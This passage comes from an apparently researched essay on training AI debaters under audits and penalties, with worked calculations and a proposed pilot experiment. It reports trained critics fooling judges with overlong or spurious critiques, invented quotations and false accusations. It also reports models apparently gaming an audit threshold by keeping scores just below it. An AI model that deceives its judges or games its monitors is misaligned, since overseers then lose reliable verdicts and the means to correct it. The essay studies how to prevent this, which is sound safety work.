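These results depended on a limit on the critic's output. In preliminary runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to believe long critiques. Kenton and colleagues add in a post about the experiment that accuracy collapsed in these runs. They think fooling the judge is the default result of debate training with current models, unless the designer restricts the players.

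They responded by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and deducting a small amount of reward for each excess word. The critic could still reason at any length in private. The limits kept training stable but did not make the critic honest. It objected to ambiguities in the wording of problems, wrote in capitals and bold type, and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic errors. Against the weakened judge, it invented quotations and falsely accused the proposer of misreading the question. A limit of 100 words may also leave an honest critic too little room to explain a subtle mistake.

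The word limit is an example of frequent, mild punishment. The code counts the words in every critique, so it catches every violation, and the deduction grows with the excess. The penalty worked, which fits the evidence in favour of frequent, mild penalties. But counting words is much easier than finding a hidden flaw, so this success doesn't show how a debater would respond to a rare penalty.

A study from July 2026, which Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work, found a more serious version of the problem. Qwen3-30B models debated questions from MATH, a set of competition problems. The judge was either a weaker eight-billion-parameter Llama model or another copy of the Qwen model. Some debates ended with the critique, while in others the proposer replied and the critic spoke last.

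The proposer's accuracy rose in every run. With the weaker judge, debate raised it more than having the judge read only the solutions, but less than using the true answers as the reward. In the longer debates, however, the judge's verdicts got worse. The weaker judge's verdicts deteriorated sharply after about 50 training steps, mostly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The stronger judge's verdicts deteriorated in the same way, but more slowly.

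The critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language, whether or not it contained an error. In the longer debates, it sometimes said at first that a solution looked correct, then denounced it in the final message, when the proposer could no longer reply. The researchers call these attacks spurious critiques. They attribute them to the rules of the game, which reward the critic only for getting a solution rejected, whether or not it is correct, and give the critic the last word.

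Solutions improved while verdicts got worse, probably because training depends on the differences between rewards, not on their level. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. It rejects most correct solutions, but they still earn more on average than wrong ones, so training still pushes the proposer towards correct answers.

The two mathematics studies seem to conflict, since debate kept the judge accurate in one and made it less accurate in the other. Kenton and colleagues suggest the July study's problems were too easy. The Qwen model could already solve most of them and judge solutions to them, so the July researchers had to handicap it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. The length of the critiques may be a simpler explanation. The July study allowed the critic several hundred words per message, and Kenton and colleagues' critic overwhelmed the judge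 until they set a much tighter limit. The July results also come from a single random seed, and the researchers report refining the debate prompts more than the prompts for the comparison without a critic.

### Penalising spurious critiques

The July study suggests a large penalty for the critic whenever the proposer can show that a critique is spurious. It also suggests that both sides submit their final statements at the same time, so that neither has the last word. The study tests neither change, and it leaves open whether such repairs would produce a sound game or whether the debaters would keep finding subtler tricks.

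The first suggestion comes closest in these experiments to a heavy penalty for dishonest argument, although it applies to the critic. The audits might not need to be rare or the penalty heavy, because a critique is much easier to audit than a long argument. A useful critique names one error in about a hundred words, and the auditor only has to check whether that error exists. Suppose a spurious critique raises the critic's reward by 0.3, and the auditor checks half of all critiques and recognises 80% of the spurious ones it checks. A penalty just above 0.75 is then enough to deter spurious critiques, and that is within the range of ordinary rewards.

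The proposer should not decide which critiques are spurious, since it would gain by rejecting all of them. An auditor with no stake in the debate can judge them if it receives only the critique and the relevant part of the solution.

Critics might respond by making no definite claim. In one of Kenton and colleagues' examples, the critic asks the judge to look carefully at a derivative and at the conclusions the proposer draws from it, but does not say that anything is wrong with them, and they were in fact correct. An auditor cannot call such a critique false, although it might still make a weak judge doubtful. One of the critic's prompts recommended this approach when the critic could not find a mistake.

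A rule that every critique must name a faulty step would prevent this, but it would also stop an honest critic from objecting to an obfuscated argument. The designer could separately let the critic request an audit without naming a step, with a small penalty if the audit finds nothing. The request should go only to the auditor, so that it cannot influence the judge's verdict.

Kenton and colleagues accept dishonest critics as long as the pressure from them makes the proposer's first answer more accurate, because that answer is the only output they keep when they use the trained model. A lying critic does more damage when its accusations help decide which arguments are audited.

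### Keeping the auditor reliable

An AI auditor that does not change during training may have weaknesses that debaters can exploit, as the judges in these experiments did. Kenton and colleagues found that the rewards a model earned from an AI judge carried over to new problems better than rewards from an answer key did. They suggest that a judge makes the same kinds of mistake on every question, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to particular problems. A trick that a debater uses to get past an auditor on one question may therefore work on many others.

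An advantage of rare audits is that a debater should be slower to learn how to fool the auditor than the judge. The judge rules on every argument, which gives the debater constant feedback about what persuades the judge, while an auditor that checks 1% of arguments gives feedback only when it occasionally catches the debater. The debater may still learn to fool the auditor by accident.

An auditor's reward also affects how well it learns to tell good work from bad. Kenton and colleagues trained two critics on problems with known answers. One was rewarded for classifying solutions as right or wrong and learned to do this reasonably well. The other was rewarded for persuading the judge of the true verdict and improved only slowly. *Critique-RL* reports a similar pattern for models that comment on another model's work. When the reward depended only on whether the other model's next attempt improved,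 the comments became more helpful, but the critics remained poor at telling good work from bad. Adding an earlier training stage that directly rewarded correct verdicts made them better at this.

Both results suggest training an auditor on questions with an answer key and rewarding it for being right rather than convincing. The training set needs to include the hardest-to-detect flaws the current debater can produce.

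Even a well-trained auditor is useful only if it knows something the judge does not. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal studied debates without training the debaters and found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about this work, advises developers to confirm that advantage before relying on debate for a new kind of task, and to check whether the judge responds to a critique by verifying the solution or simply believes the critique. Developers can apply the same two checks to an auditor and to the system that turns its report into a penalty.

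People still have to carry out some of these checks. In their post, Kenton and colleagues expect people to use their judgement in designing the rules of debate, auditing the results and revising the rules in response. These audits would measure how well the training works and would not directly change any debater's reward.

Penalising whatever a monitor flags can also teach a model to conceal the behaviour instead of giving it up. Wang and colleagues found a possible sign of this in their chat models. In some runs, a response was audited whenever two automatic scorers disagreed about it by more than a fixed amount. Disagreement scores then bunched just below that threshold, with an excess of 3.7%, compared with 0.1% under random audits. The 3.7% estimate is imprecise, with an interval from 0.1% to 7.5%. The targeted audits also became more frequent than planned, rising from 5% to 8.2% of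 responses, because the scorers disagreed more as training went on. Each targeted audit improved the model about as much as a random one did.

Targeting worked much better in the programming experiments by Li, Wang and colleagues. The targeted audits started with the groups in which the fewest solutions had passed the weak test, and cheating fell to near zero within about ten training steps in all three runs. Random audits used about twice as many checks but left cheating between 36% and 56% late in training. The size of the penalty also mattered, since targeted audits did no better than random ones when a caught solution received only the reward that the stronger test would have given it.

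These two results may differ because the model could influence the choice of audits more easily in one experiment than in the other. Changing a single response can move its disagreement score below a threshold, whereas the number of passes in a group depends on all the solutions in it. Neither experiment involved debaters, and most work of this kind does not use especially rare audits. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), for example, audited each accepted response with a probability of 25%, 50% or 100%. Even so, a developer who audits suspicious debates more often would benefit from choosing warning signs that a debater cannot remove by rewording one argument.

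## Sparing honest arguments that are long or hard to check

A penalty heavy enough to deter obfuscation will also punish some honest debaters. Auditors sometimes condemn sound arguments, and honest debaters sometimes make mistakes that auditors rightly find. Both are more likely in longer arguments, because each extra step is another chance for an error. A debater can avoid these penalties by defending only what it can show in a few easy steps, or by refusing to commit to an answer. Economists call this overdeterrence, where people give up useful activities because they might be punished by mistake or for an innocent error. In debate, it would discourage the complicated work that the method is meant to supervise.

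### What a false alarm costs

An argument without a flaw goes to audit with probability *a*. The auditor condemns it with probability *e*, and the debater then loses *F*, so the expected cost is *a* × *e* × *F*. The smallest penalty that deters obfuscation is about *g* ÷ (*a* × *d*). At that penalty, the cost to a flawless argument is

*a* × *e* × *g* ÷ (*a* × *d*) = *g* × *e*/*d*.

Auditing less often doesn't lower the expected penalty for honest debaters. Halving the number of audits halves the number of false alarms, but the penalty for each one has to double to deter dishonesty equally well. To protect honest debaters, a designer has to make the auditor more accurate.

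The auditor has to be very accurate on each step. Suppose it checks every step of a sound 200-step argument and wrongly flags 0.5% of sound steps. All 200 steps pass only 37% of the time, so *e*, the chance that at least one is wrongly flagged, is 63%. If the auditor recognises a bad step 70% of the time, the sound argument loses, on average, 0.9 times what a debater could gain from obfuscation. If that gain is 1, the loss is nearly as large as the most the argument could gain from the verdict.

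The simplest remedy is to have a second auditor check each flagged step, and to penalise the debater only if both auditors object. If their mistakes are independent, both wrongly flag a given sound step once in 40,000 times, and *e* falls to about 0.5%. The extra work is small, since a sound 200-step argument has one wrongly flagged step on average. However, requiring both auditors to object also lowers the detection probability. If the second auditor also recognises 70% of bad steps, *d* drops to 49%, and at an audit probability of 1% the penalty has to rise from about 143 to about 204.

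| Steps in a sound argument | False-alarm rate, one auditor | Expected cost (share of *g*) | False-alarm rate, two auditors | Expected cost (share of *g*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.5% | 0.14 | 0.05% | 0.001 |
| 200 | 63% | 0.90 | 0.5% | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 1.42 | 2.5% | 0.05 |

Two AI auditors are unlikely to make independent mistakes, especially if they are copies of one model, which will tend to misread the same steps. If the second auditor repeats 10% of the first one's mistakes, the false-alarm rate for 200 steps is 9.5%, and at 30% it rises to 26%. Using a different model for the second auditor would help, as would asking it to work out the step from scratch without seeing the objection.

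In the cases so far, the debater could always give a short honest argument that audits never condemn. Some questions have no such argument, and false alarms then weaken deterrence as well. A single auditor condemns 63% of sound 200-step arguments and 89% of those with one bad step, some of them for the wrong reason. With a penalty of 143, the debater loses an average of 1.27 by obfuscating and 0.90 by arguing honestly. The difference of 0.37 doesn't outweigh a gain of 1. Restoring deterrence would require a penalty of about 390, and the debater would then lose about 2.5 on average with a sound argument, far more than it could win. With two independent auditors, a penalty of about 205 is enough, and the debater loses 0.01 on average with a sound argument.

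False alarms also make up a larger share of penalties as training reduces obfuscation. Suppose two independent auditors examine 1,000 arguments of 200 steps, 5% of them obfuscated. They catch about 25 obfuscated arguments and wrongly condemn about five sound ones. If training then cuts obfuscation to 0.1%, auditing 1,000 arguments still produces about five false alarms but catches an obfuscated argument only about half the time. About nine in ten of the heavy penalties then fall on sound arguments, which pushes the model away from making long ones.

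### Why people stay away when enforcers make mistakes

Economists have studied what happens when people can avoid a rule by not taking part in the activity it covers. According to *Unexpected Effects of Expected Sanctions* (Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov, 2020), Png (1986) was the first to analyse this choice together with errors in enforcement. Png found that errors discourage people from taking part, and argued that rewards for compliance can offset the effect. *Accuracy in the Determination of Liability* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) then explained why reducing errors is valuable to society and how errors change the best probability and size of sanctions.

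Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov give the example of a landlord who would never discriminate but leaves the rental business because a court might wrongly find otherwise. They show that when people can leave in this way, heavier penalties can reduce the number who follow the rule. In their worked example, an inspector checks everyone and is right three quarters of the time. People's costs of following the rule are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Some people gain 1.5 from the activity and others 0.5.

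Suppose a fifth of the population has a lot to gain and the rest have little. With a penalty of 1, half of those with a lot to gain follow the rule and the other half violate it, while a quarter of those with little to gain follow it and the rest stay out. With a penalty of 2, everyone with a lot to gain follows the rule and everyone else stays out. The heavier penalty ends all violations, which had involved 10% of the population, but it also cuts the share following the rule from 30% to 20%.

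In general, when an inspector is right with probability *q*, a slightly heavier penalty reduces the number of people who comply if the fraction of them with a lot to gain is below (1 − *q*)/*q*. That threshold is a third at 75% accuracy and about 5% at 95% accuracy.

A debater can choose whether to commit to an answer that needs a long argument. A heavier penalty makes it more careful if the long argument earns much more reward than a vague or easy one, but leads it to drop the long argument if the difference is small. The second case may be common, because judges often distrust long arguments. The debater would then stop giving honest long arguments, with no drop in reward that might alert the developer.

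In Immordino and Polo's (2008) model, from *Judicial Errors and Innovative Activity*, mistaken punishment similarly discourages firms from investing in innovation, because they might not be allowed to use what they discover. When innovations are likely to be beneficial on average, the best policy is to leave firms alone. Debaters also have to discover new kinds of argument during training, and penalizing unfamiliar but sound ones would discourage that search.

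A risk-neutral debater responds only to the difference between a flawed argument's chance of being condemned and a sound one's. Condemning one more in every hundred sound arguments therefore weakens deterrence as much as missing one more in every hundred flawed ones. In an experiment where people contributed to a shared fund, Markussen, Putterman and Tyran (2014) likewise found that mistakenly fining full contributors damaged cooperation as much as letting free riders escape. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, show that punishing the innocent does more damage if people dislike risk or losses. Plain policy-gradient training doesn't make a debater dislike either, so treating the two errors as equally harmful is a reasonable starting point.

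### Innocent errors and hidden flaws

Better auditors cannot solve the other half of the problem, which is that honest debaters make real mistakes. If an honest debater makes a mistake in 0.1% of its steps, a 200-step argument contains at least one real flaw 18% of the time, and a 1,000-step argument 63% of the time. An auditor who finds such a flaw has made no error. If the penalty is at the deterrent minimum and audits find innocent flaws as easily as obfuscated ones, the 200-step argument loses 0.18 × *g* on average, however good the auditor is.

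The law can treat such cases in two ways. Under strict liability, people pay for the harm they cause however careful they were. Under fault-based liability, they pay only if their behaviour fell below a required standard. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, compare the two with an example. An act causes $1,000 of harm, the authorities detect it 25% of the time, and a precaution costing $700 would prevent it. A fine of $4,000 makes the expected fine equal to the harm. Under a fault rule, people would rather spend $700 on the precaution than face an expected fine of $1,000.

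Under a fault rule, raising the fine to $40,000 would do no further damage, because anyone who takes the precaution escapes it. That is very attractive for debate, where the penalties are enormous and honest debaters should be safe from them. But Polinsky and Shavell add that this protection holds only if enforcers make no mistakes, and that a fault rule requires enforcers to know more. They have to decide what level of care was right and whether the person took it, whereas strict liability requires them only to establish the harm. Schwartz (1998) similarly notes in *Legal Error* that the negligence rule is general, so a judge or jury has to work out what it required in each case.

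If a fault rule penalised only flaws that the debater knew about, a debater could escape the penalty through obfuscation, by making an argument that it knows contains a flaw without knowing where the flaw is.

A workable fault rule would therefore have to depend on whether the debater believed its conclusion. The developer could put the original question to a saved copy of the debater that has no argument to win. If the copy gives a different answer nine times out of ten, the flaw was probably not an innocent mistake. But the test may stop working once rewards depend on it, because training would favour a model that gives the same false answer in both settings. The developer would then lose a useful way of finding out what the model believes.

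Strict liability has the advantage that it can encourage honest debaters to check their arguments before committing to them, if checking can reveal their errors. Kaplow and Shavell (1996), in *Accuracy in the Assessment of Damages*, point out that measuring harm accurately cannot influence people who don't know what harm they might cause, but can encourage them to find out before they act. If checking cuts an honest debater's error rate from 0.1% to 0.02% per step, the chance of a flaw in a 200-step argument falls from 18% to 4%. An obfuscator gains nothing by checking, because removing the flaw would also remove the support for its false conclusion.

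Strict liability seems the better basis for audits because an auditor can examine an argument much more reliably than a debater's state of mind. But it needs some relief for innocent errors.

### When a penalty makes silence the best answer

A debater that isn't sure of its answer can also decline to give one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, work out when it should. Most tests of language models award 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so guessing never lowers a model's score. Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for errors and stating the deduction in the prompt.

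Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one loses *F*, and abstaining earns 0. A model with confidence *c* in its answer expects *c* − (1 − *c*)*F*, which is positive only if

*c* > *F* ÷ (1 + *F*).

A penalty of 1 therefore requires 50% confidence, and a penalty of 9 requires 90%. (Kalai and colleagues list a penalty of 2 for a 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3.)

In debate, this threshold limits how long an honest argument can be. The table assumes that each step has a 0.1% chance of error, that any error makes the answer wrong, and that every wrong answer brings the penalty.

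| Penalty | Confidence needed | Longest argument worth giving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 692 steps |
| 3 | 75% | 287 steps |
| 9 | 90% | 105 steps |
| 100 | 99% | 9 steps |

Rare audits are gentler than the last row suggests, because most wrong answers escape. If a persuasive argument earns 1 whether or not it is right, and audits catch a flawed one with probability *p*, the debater should answer when

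*c* > 1 − 1 ÷ (*pF*).

With a catch rate of 0.5% and a penalty of 400, the confidence threshold is only 50%. A model that accounted for the penalty but not the catch rate would use the earlier formula, require 99.75% confidence and hardly ever answer. Developers who state the penalty in the prompt should also state the catch rate.

It is doubtful that models would use either number. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of small open models, with three to eight billion parameters, on trivia questions under Kalai and colleagues' rule. With the threshold at 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, when abstention should have risen. The models were responding to the explicit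 option to abstain and hardly to the threshold. Without the extra line, all 12 scored worse at the 75% threshold than they would have by always abstaining.

Larger models do somewhat better. In a follow-up by Kalai and colleagues, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose. According to Moon, however, all four still scored lower at thresholds of 75% and 90% than they would have by always abstaining. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports similar partial compliance, in which a rise of one percentage point in a model's confidence offset only about 0.66 points of the instructed threshold.

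These experiments tested instructions, whereas training with real penalties could teach a model to judge better when to abstain. It could also teach the model to abstain every time, which Moon reports happened in earlier work that used reinforcement learning with abstention as an option. Group-based training would make such a collapse hard to reverse, because a group made up entirely of abstentions gives the model no training signal to start arguing again.

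### When a few fact-checks make verdicts worse

Audits that are accurate but too shallow can also hurt honest debaters. In a 2026 experiment with untrained debaters, two copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model argued about three invented continents. Both debaters had a page-length description of each continent's politics and history. The judge did not see the descriptions, but could send a limited number of factual claims to another model that did. That model replied that the text supported the claim, contradicted it or didn't address it.

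The table shows the share of debates the dishonest side won. Each figure comes from 318 debates, except the one for 20 checks, which comes from 39.

| Judge | No checks | 1 check | 2 checks | 5 checks | 20 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0% |
| 8 billion parameters | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | not tested |

One or two checks made the larger judge four to five times as likely to side with the dishonest debater. In about 60% of the cases where checks turned a right verdict into a wrong one, this judge had asked about a true or nearly true claim by the honest debater, and the fact-checking model had answered that it was false. One such claim was that a government had paid a fine of iron "without dispute". The text recorded the payment and didn't mention any dispute. The fact-checking model should have replied that the text didn't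 address the claim, but it replied "no".

The smaller judge usually went wrong in another way. It asked about a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, learned that it was true, and concluded that the dishonest side had the better case.

The perfect score with 20 checks comes from only 39 debates, so the true rate could be as high as 9%. The experimenter suspected that the mistaken fact-checks came from the design of the experiment rather than a deep problem with debate. Still, the rise from 1.9% to 9.4% is large, and the same kind of mistake could plausibly occur in a real audit. An honest debater might write "without dispute" loosely, and a strict auditor who found no support for it would deduct 200 points for two words that don't affect the conclusion.

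The auditor should distinguish a claim that the evidence contradicts from one that the evidence doesn't mention, and only a contradiction should bring the full penalty. The auditor should also report whether the claim matters to the conclusion. Confirming a minor claim should not count in the argument's favour, or debaters will fill their arguments with true but minor statements.

### The cost of making solutions easy to check

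If penalties fall mainly on arguments that are hard to check, debaters will learn to write ones that are easy to check. This is partly good, because much of the length in a model's argument may be unnecessary. But researchers at OpenAI found in 2024 that training models to write arguments that are easy to check can also reduce accuracy.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions and earned reward when they convinced a much smaller model, the verifier. The solutions had to be correct when the prover was in its helpful role and wrong when it was in its sneaky role. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions from the earlier rounds, marked against an answer key.

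For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover only to get the right answer. It became the most accurate, but its solutions grew long, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became almost unreadable. People given 45 seconds per solution got worse at telling whether its solutions were correct. The helpful prover's solutions stayed as easy to judge as the original model's and became more accurate with each round, but never as accurate as the other prover's. The researchers call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

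The tax may be smaller with today's models, and the gap had narrowed in the later rounds. The experiment used grade-school problems, which have short solutions, so it didn't test cases where even the shortest sound argument is very long. The tax could be higher in those cases, because a debater pushed to be checkable might have to abandon the correct answer, not just change its style. The rule against over-sensitive arguments has a more severe form of the same drawback, since it rejects ordinary mathematical proofs.

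Kirchner and colleagues suggest separating the model's reasoning from its proof that the answer is correct. In debate, the proposer could think privately at any length and then write a separate argument for the judge and auditor. Penalties would apply only to flaws in that argument, so the model could still explore a complicated problem freely. The argument would still have to be as long as the subject requires.

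### Protecting honest debaters from heavy penalties

Having a second auditor confirm each flaw catches most false alarms, and a right of appeal can keep many innocent errors from being punished. When an audit finds a flaw, the developer can show the faulty step to the proposer and let it write a replacement. An honest proposer can often do this, because its conclusion is true and a sound argument for it probably exists. An obfuscator can only move the flaw, most likely into the replacement if the auditor has already examined the other steps properly. The replacement is far shorter than the original argument, so it is easier to check.

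Suppose honest debaters repair 90% of their innocent errors, while obfuscators get a bad repair past the auditor 30% of the time. The chance of catching an obfuscated argument then falls from 49% to 34%, so the penalty must rise by about two fifths. Even so, the average loss from innocent errors in a 200-step argument falls from 18% of the gain to less than 3%. The proposer should get only one repair attempt, because an obfuscator with many attempts would eventually succeed.

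Graded penalties help in a similar way without another round of argument. The auditor checks whether the conclusion still holds once the faulty step is corrected, and the developer imposes a much smaller penalty if it does. If four fifths of innocent errors leave the conclusion intact and draw a hundredth of the full penalty, the average penalty for innocent errors in the 200-step argument falls from 18% of the gain to about 4%. Grading also preserves marginal deterrence. But it gives an obfuscator a reason to make its flaw look minor, so the auditor has to write out the corrected argument instead of accepting the proposer's claim that the conclusion still holds.

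The developer could also follow Png and give a bonus for passing an audit. Suppose an honest 200-step argument fails 9% of its audits, mostly because of innocent errors, and an obfuscated one fails 49%. At an audit probability of 1%, a penalty of 230 and a bonus of 24 roughly cancel out for the honest argument, while the obfuscated one still loses slightly more than 1 on average. A single bonus for arguments of every length would favour short ones, which pass more often, so the developer would have to set a separate bonus for each length. The bonus should not replace the penalty. When Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov replace the penalty of 1 in their example with a reward of 1, half of the people with little to gain take part and break the rule, hoping that the inspector will make a mistake.

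An honest debater should also be able to say where it is unsure, so the developer could let the proposer mark up to ten steps as doubtful and penalize a flaw in a marked step much less. This helps honest debaters more than obfuscators, because honest doubts tend to be concentrated in a few steps. If ten steps of a 200-step argument each have a 1.6% chance of error and the other 190 each have a 0.02% chance, marking those ten cuts the chance of an unmarked flaw from 18% to under 4%. In the logic construction with 1,024 bottom claims, the obfuscator does not know which one is false, so marking ten of them includes the false one only about 1% of the time. An obfuscator with two or three doubtful steps could mark them all, but the judge would see the marks and have good reason to doubt the conclusion.

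Asking for a probability for every step would be less useful. Each of the 1,024 claims has a 99.9% chance of being true, so a dishonest debater could accurately report its confidence in each one without revealing anything. The developer should also ask how likely the whole argument is to be sound, because a debater who knows the conclusion is false can't answer that honestly and still win.

Finally, the developer can reward an honest "I don't know". If obfuscation earns 1 and the only honest alternative is to abstain and earn 0, the debater gains 1 by obfuscating. A reward of 0.3 for abstaining reduces that gain to 0.7. The penalty needed to deter obfuscation then falls by 30%, and so does the expected loss from false alarms and innocent errors. However, too large a reward would lead debaters to abstain when they could argue honestly. At the lower penalty, a 200-step argument loses about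 0.13 on average to innocent errors. If it persuades the judge half the time, it earns 0.37 on average, only slightly more than abstaining. With a reward of 0.4, the debater would do better to abstain.

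## Testing the scheme before relying on it

A developer should test the scheme in a small experiment before relying on it. The most informative experiment varies how often penalties are applied and adjusts their size to keep the expected penalty constant. A rational debater would behave the same way at every frequency, so any difference would come from how the model learns.

### A task with a known answer and a hidden flaw

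Suppose the developer prepares several thousand large numbers, half of them primes and half products of two different large primes. For each number, the proposer either admits that it is composite or claims that it is prime. To support a claim, the proposer splits the possible factors up to the number's square root into 100 ranges and states, for each range, that it contains no factor. All 100 statements are true if the number is prime, but exactly one is false if it is composite, and only the developer knows which one.

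The prompt gives both debaters the result of a primality test, so the proposer knows when it is defending a false conclusion. The judge sees only the claim and the critic's attack, and the critic has a reason to attack every claim. An accepted claim earns the proposer 1 and an admission earns 0, so the proposer can gain at most 1 by obfuscating. Ordinary debate would also reward an accepted admission, but the pilot needs a task on which dishonesty earns more than honesty. If false claims earn only 0.6 on average from the judge's votes, the true gain is 0.6, and the developer should scale every penalty down to match.

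The true claims about primes are honest arguments that are long and hard to check, and they look exactly like the false ones. Competition mathematics with the usual scoring would be a more realistic second task, but a wrong answer there may be an honest mistake.

### Eight versions of the training run

A short program can replace the auditor at first. It looks up the answer, flags a random half of the false claims it checks, and never flags a true one. This keeps *d* at 0.5 and *e* at 0 for the whole run. The developer then trains without audits and at three audit rates, running each setting with and without dividing advantages by their standard deviation. The last two columns give the results expected from the earlier calculations.

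| Audit probability | Penalty | Expected penalty | Obfuscation without the division | Obfuscation with the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | none | 0 | Rises | Rises |
| 100% | 4 | 2 | Falls quickly | Falls, then levels off |
| 10% | 40 | 2 | Falls | Rises |
| 1% | 400 | 2 | Falls on average, but unevenly between runs | Rises |

Even auditing everything may not be enough with the division. A full audit catches half of the false claims, which is exactly the break-even rate once a group contains only one false claim.

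*Research update*, Wells and colleagues' July 2026 study of Qwen debaters, provides a template for the training. Each step used 64 questions with eight debates on each, and the code subtracted the average reward separately for proposers and critics. This separation matters here because, with a shared average, a penalty of 400 on one proposer would give all eight critics on that question an undeserved advantage of 25. The code also has to allow rewards as low as −399, and the developer should record how often gradient clipping shrinks an update that contains a catch.

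The results would be easier to interpret with a control in which the code penalises as many arguments as in the 1% version but picks them regardless of whether they are false. If obfuscation also falls in the control, the cause is probably disruption from huge penalties rather than deterrence.

The other addition is to state the audit rule in the prompt, which the main versions don't do. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models choose between truthful and distorted reports under different audit rules. Models almost always followed the incentive when they saw the expected payoff of each option, but they chose the truthful report much less often when they saw only a description of the rule. The developer should therefore test both wordings.

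### Catches, runs and cost

When the expected penalty is twice the gain, a run needs up to 16 catches before the average loss from obfuscation can be distinguished from chance. The next table shows how long that takes at 512 debates per step if obfuscation stays at its starting rate.

| Audit probability | Catches needed | Obfuscated arguments needed | Steps if 5% are obfuscated | Steps if 25% are obfuscated |
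|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 15 | about 300 | 12 | 3 |
| 1% | 16 | about 3,200 | 125 | 25 |

The pilot should start with a debater that obfuscates often. If brief preliminary training leads it to claim that half of the composites are prime, 25% of all debates will contain an obfuscated argument. At that rate, a run of 100 steps with 1% of debates audited would produce about 64 catches, and fewer if obfuscation declined. If only 5% of debates contained an obfuscated argument at the start, the same run would produce about 13 catches, too few to distinguish a failed deterrent from bad luck.

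Each version also needs several runs. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, ran every set-up ten times with different random seeds. Ten is a sensible minimum if the outcome is whether a run ends in obfuscation. If none of the ten runs under full audits ends in obfuscation, at least five of the ten under rare audits must for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. With only three runs of each version, the difference would not be significant even if all three runs under rare audits ended in obfuscation and none did under full audits.

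Wells and colleagues put the cost of 100 training steps at about $250 for a 30-billion-parameter model and messages of up to 768 tokens. Eighty such runs would cost about $20,000, not counting the additions. Longer arguments would raise the cost, and so would a real auditor, which would have to check 51,200 debates in each run with a 100% audit rate.

### Choosing a judge

The number task deliberately gives the judge no way to tell true claims from false ones, so almost any judge that accepts a fair share of claims will work. The judge for the mathematics problems needs to be chosen more carefully. If it detects every false argument, there is nothing to deter, and if it cannot use a critique, the critic serves no purpose.

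*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* and the post *When does debate help a weak judge?* report a study that tested where that lower limit lies. A strong model, the proposer, solved each problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. For comparison, the judge read the solution alone, or the solution with further arguments from the proposer but no critic. The scores below are the average of how well the judge recognised right solutions and how well it recognised wrong ones, and 1 is perfect.

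| Task | Debater and judge | Solution alone | Proposer argues, no critic | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| Logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Logic puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
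| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

The researchers conclude that debate helps only when the judge's capability is above a minimum that depends on the task. Judges below that minimum summarised the critic's objections instead of checking them. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 82% of its correct programming verdicts without a critic, but in only 31% of those after a debate. The three judges with clear gains on programming or logic did their own checking in at least 91% of cases after a debate.

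The floor is less well established than the gains. On mathematics, the gpt-oss pair did better with debate than with one-sided argument, but no better than when the judge saw the solution alone, so the critic seems only to have undone the damage from the proposer's advocacy. The stronger Qwen judge was above the floor but still relied heavily on its critic. Its recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Harder questions could explain part of that drop, but the researchers suspect that judges mostly accept a better critic's verdict without checking it. Each judge also came from the same family of models as its critic.

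The developer should therefore test the judge in the same way before the pilot, using the solution alone as the baseline and including critiques that are wrong.

### Selecting the best of many arguments

A developer can get some idea of what a debate rewards without training a model. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N answers to a question, and the highest-scoring answer stands in for what training would favour. The scalable oversight team at Arcadia Alignment applied this to both sides of a debate in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026). For each question, a model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6, without hidden reasoning, as the debater and Qwen3.6-35B as the judge. The 28 questions came from programming, formal proofs and visual puzzles, and were chosen because Sonnet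 solved them at most 60% of the time.

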